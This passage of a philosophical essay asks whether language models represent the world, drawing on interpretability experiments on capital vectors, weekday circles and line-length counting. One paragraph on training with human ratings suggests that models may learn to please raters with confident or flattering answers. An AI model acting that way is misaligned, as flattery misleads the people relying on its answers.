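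They also found single units whose activations follow dates. They prompted the smallest model with text saying that a certain song, film or book "was written in 19" and held one of these units at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted. The model therefore uses the unit, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses relations between dates.

In an experiment that Williams describes, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two other language models. They pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probes associated with a city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them towards those values helped slightly. This comes closer to testing whether the match matters, because it weakens the match and measures the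 effect on performance.

### Two steps from words to the world

Even if a model's activations match the world, the model may not rely on that match. Williams describes a rival explanation in which the activations match the statistics of words, and those statistics match the world. For example, "navy" might share more contexts with "blue" than with "orange", and a model that predicts words needs to track this. Its activations would then be arranged like the colours themselves, but only as a side effect of tracking how the words are used.

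The simpler methods use only the contexts of words, so their figures make this explanation hard to dismiss. Similarly, Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier researchers had recovered the approximate positions of cities from how often their names occur together. In 2012 Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of the fictional Middle-earth.

The world still belongs in the explanation alongside the statistics. City names occur together in text partly because the cities are close, so geography helps explain the text. Similarly, a mapmaker may work entirely from surveyors' notes, and the map is still about the country rather than the notes. But people use the map to travel through the country. Before we can say that a language model's codes are also about the world, we need to know what they help the model do, and whether it uses the relations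 between them at all.

### Adding a vector to get a capital

Word vectors can sometimes answer questions by arithmetic. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the example

Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome

so the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same for France and Italy. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that a language model takes a similar step when it answers questions. They studied GPT2-Medium as follows:

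1. They told the model that the capital of France is Paris and asked for the capital of Poland.
2. After each layer, they checked which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In one stretch of layers it was "Poland", and then at layer 19 it changed to "Warsaw".
3. They recorded the vector that the feed-forward part of layer 19 had added to the activations. (A transformer layer has one part that draws on earlier tokens and a feed-forward part that doesn't.)
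4. They put this vector into a run on nonsense text, "table mug free China" over and over, at the point where the model was about to produce "China".

The model now favoured "Beijing". Since the vector came from a question about Poland, it contained nothing specific to China. The model's codes must therefore be arranged so that one step leads from both countries to their capitals:

China + v ≈ Beijing, where Poland + v ≈ Warsaw

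Across 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the correct capital's average place in the model's ranking of next words from about 10th to about 3rd. The capital came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% the vector had no real effect, perhaps because the training data contained too little about those countries. Sometimes it led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The method also worked for turning verbs into the past tense, but not for relations in which one item has several partners.

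*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar effect in ordinary sentences. With a country-capital vector added, the model GPT-J continued a sentence about visiting Grenada by mentioning "the capital, St. George's".

These results resemble the rotation test for networks on a ring, where a change measured at one place also worked at others. They go further because Merullo and colleagues took the vector from the model's own processing. The feed-forward parts of later layers also seem unlikely to have been looking up each capital separately, since the experimenters replaced their output, from layer 18 onwards, with the recorded vector. Williams speculates that the model measures the step from "France" to "Paris" in the example and then takes the same step from "Poland". If so, its processing would clearly be sensitive to a relation between codes. Merullo and colleagues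 didn't test this, and the vector might instead be a general instruction to name a capital.

The target remains uncertain too. The step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" matches the political relation between a country and its capital, but it also matches a pattern in how people use the two words.

### Weekdays on a circle

Weekdays repeat, so a circle is a natural way to arrange them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circular codes for days and months in several language models. It also tested the models on 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B 29, and GPT-2 8. Random guessing would get about 7 right. GPT-2 has the circle too, so finding a circle is weak evidence that a model can calculate with it.

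For the two more capable models, Engels and colleagues changed the day encoded on the circle and set the rest of the activations to their average values. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer. The circle therefore carries the information about the starting day that the model uses. In Mistral, they also tested points throughout the inside of the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

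But the lookup network with circular codes from the ring example would also pass these tests. To show that a language model differs from this network, we would need evidence that the model gets from Monday to Wednesday by a step that relies on the arrangement of the codes.

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" has a code slightly closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" one slightly closer to Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the code round the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, so the model in effect treated points near a weekday as that day.

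The time of day moved the code by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the time of day did. Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the code for Wednesday towards a neighbouring day. This had almost no effect on the predicted hour, whereas moving the code in a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Sentences that left it unclear which of two days was meant didn't produce codes that filled the gaps between days, and neither did nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

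Separate states can still form a structural representation, as the dots on a map do. There are only seven days, so a model doesn't need a code halfway between Monday and Tuesday. The result mainly counts against the assumption that every point on a curve through the codes means something. It doesn't show whether the model uses the order of the seven states when it adds days. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work by other researchers that found that the statistics of the training data can produce such shapes, and that a model may have a circular code without using it in the calculation.

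### Counting characters in a line

The clearest example of a usable geometry comes from a more ordinary task. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to start each new line at the right point. Its input is tokens rather than an image of the page, so it must compute how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this.

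Researchers found that when a language model has to break lines of text, it adds up the lengths of the tokens in the current line and represents the total as a position on a curve in activation space. Parts of the model twist this curve, which lets the model estimate how far away the end of the line is. The model then arranges its estimates so that a simple linear rule can determine whether to break the line.

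A simplified version, in which the counts lie on an arc with one degree per character, shows why twisting would help. If the width is 80 and the line has 74 characters so far, turning the code for 74 by 6 degrees gives the code for 80. The same turn takes 64 to 70 and 54 to 60. A component that turns every code by 6 degrees and compares the result with the code for the line's width can therefore detect that six characters are left, whatever the width. It doesn't need a separate entry for every combination of width and count.

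Gurnee and colleagues also describe the same activations as features, each active for some of the counts, and compare them to place cells. Each feature looks like a receptor for particular line lengths, but together the features form a curve whose shape the model uses to find the difference between two quantities. The same states can therefore be described both as receptors and as a structural representation, as the rat's place cells may be.

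The researchers tested their account by intervening on the model. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, which they call "visual illusions". The model's estimate of a line's length can therefore be wrong, and any representation must be capable of error. This makes line length a better candidate for a structural representation than colours, cities or weekdays. But line length is a property of text. The octopus could also count the characters in a telegram, so the example does not help answer Bender and Koller's objection.

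### A capital that moves

Williams responds to the octopus thought experiment by first considering what a language model succeeds at. On Shea's account, an exploited correspondence must explain success at a task, so we can't tell which correspondence a model exploits until we know what its task is.

Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it at first. A language model trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", as most people do. The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict the words that people are likely to write.

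To decide between these descriptions, Williams looks at how the model got its dispositions, as Shea does for animals. For a language model, that means looking at its training.

*Pretraining* teaches a model to predict the next token. The training program usually measures the error as

error = −log P(the token that actually came next)

and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose that 60% of the texts containing a certain phrase about Australia's capital continue with "Canberra", and 40% with "Sydney". The model gets the lowest average error by giving the two words probabilities of 60% and 40%. A text that says "Sydney" pushes the weights towards "Sydney" even though it is wrong. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text.

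Companies often train their language models further on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and the companies use that network's scores to adjust the language model. If the raters favour honest and helpful answers, the training rewards answers partly because of what they mean. According to Williams, a model trained this way can therefore have the task of giving true answers.

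The difference between the two kinds of training may be smaller than this suggests. In the example, raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also approve of "Warsaw". They directly reward answers that match their beliefs, which are usually true, just as what people write usually is. Williams could reply that the raters are at least trying to reward true answers, and would change their ratings if they learned about the move. That seems to make truth a better explanation of the model's habits. But if raters often prefer confident or flattering answers, the training will also have given the model the task of pleasing them.

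Williams thinks a model's task leaves open what the model represents. A model that only predicts text might still use a map of the real world. To continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from a country's true capital and choose a plausible mistake. It could also rely directly on which words go together. Similarly, a model whose task is to give true answers might do so using word statistics alone.

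The difference is easiest to find where facts and word statistics diverge. "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja", although Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. Williams proposes altering the geometry of a layer to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves the model more. Improvement means more accurate predictions of text for a model with only pretraining, and more truthful answers for a model trained on ratings.

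Chen and colleagues' experiment on cities falls short of this test in two ways. Chen and colleagues scored the models' answers against the facts, although the models had only pretraining. They also altered only the match with real geography, so we can't compare it with the match to word statistics. Williams therefore concludes that a text-only model *could* represent the world, but that nobody has yet shown which correspondences such models exploit.

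### Whether several theories agree

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They list five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board |
| These states affect behaviour | Changing the board code changes the predicted moves |
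| They support reasoning of a familiar kind | A network learned a general method for modular addition |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | Colour words, directions |
| A selective process produced them | Training keeps weights that reduce error |

Agreement among these theories is not strong evidence, because most of their conditions are easy to meet. A thermostat's strip meets all of them except the one about reasoning. Anyone who accepts Ramsey's complaint about receptors will therefore want to know whether language models meet that condition, and whether they use the structure that mirrors the world.

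The evidence about reasoning is mixed. Othello-GPT and the network that learned modular addition were small networks, each trained on a single task, so they show what such networks can learn, not what a general language model has learned from text. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study by Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-4 stories about makeshift tools and asked whether a given object counted as a mop. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to the object's physical structure and use than to why somebody had made it. But Musker and Pavlick looked only at its answers and were reluctant to conclude that it had a causal model of mops.

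An experiment by Roma Patel and Pavlick is more relevant to structure. They gave GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, with a few examples labelling the 1's position. When the examples covered only northerly and easterly positions, GPT-3 could still label southerly and westerly ones. It could do so even when the whole scheme was rotated, so it wasn't just recalling familiar pairings. It could also generalise from reds to blues when given colours as numerical codes.

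This suggests that the relations between the model's concepts contribute to its success, since they let it extend a few examples to new cases. It also suggests a reply to Bender and Koller. If the octopus had learned how the direction words are related, it might work out the other directions once someone showed it which way is north. The grids were text, however, so GPT-3 was still connecting words with other symbols.

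In a further reply to the octopus argument, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is a causal chain from cats to the model, though a long one, because cats cause people to write about cats and this writing affects the model's activations. Williams is doubtful about this because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a capable model could form hypotheses about what produced the text, as scientists do about particles they can't see. They admit that there is little direct evidence that models do this.

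They have no firm view about the catapult itself. They say that the octopus clearly carries information about the catapult, because it can predict what the islanders will say. This is hard to reconcile with the story, in which the octopus is supposed to fail when the catapult comes up. Whether it fails should depend on what it has learned. It will fail if it has only memorised which signals follow which, but it might give useful advice if it has learned how messages about wood, rope, weight and throwing fit together. Current language models can often discuss a device that somebody has just made up, so the claim that training on text could never produce this ability now looks weak. It is still unclear whether the models succeed by using relations that match the physical world.

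They answer the charge that language models are only "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns in text, by arguing that representing the world could be an efficient *means* of predicting the next word. This is similar to Williams's point about tasks. Some grasp of physics, for example, helps in predicting a physics textbook. The argument is a good reason to expect useful internal models, but we can't infer from it which parts of the world they cover.

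Goldstein and Levinstein think that ChatGPT represents the world, but they do not conclude that it has a mind. They hold that beliefs and desires require both representing the world and having stable goals and plans, and they find the evidence about whether ChatGPT has such goals and plans inconclusive.

### Images and tools

Many systems still called language models now take images as well as text. In a vision-language model, a picture of a cat and the word "cat" produce activations in the same space. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes Bender and Koller's objection fragile, because such models have a similar architecture to text-only ones but also receive input from the things words are about. Bender and Koller's octopus, for example, would be in a much better position if the islanders could send it photographs of the catapult.

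Images mostly help a model develop receptors. They don't guarantee that it uses relations between its states, or that its activations match the world more closely. In a preliminary test, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between text-only models and two early vision-language models in how well their representations of colour words matched colour space, even though seeing colours is the obvious way to learn how they are related.

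Acting in the world matters more for Williams's argument because it changes what counts as success. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot controlled partly by a language model. If someone tells it that they have spilled a drink, it breaks the request into steps, such as finding a sponge and going to the spill, and carries them out. It fails if it goes to the wrong place, however plausible its plan sounds. Systems that work through a web browser are an intermediate case. The browser may still return text, but that text depends on what the system did and on the current state of the world. If Poland had moved its capital, a system that looked up the answer could get the new one.

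On Shea's account, though, connecting a model that learned only to predict text to a robot doesn't by itself give the model the task of cleaning up spills. The model might acquire that task once it has learned from its successes and failures in controlling the robot. The text-only premise therefore still applies to much of what such systems learn in pretraining, even when it is false of the system as a whole.
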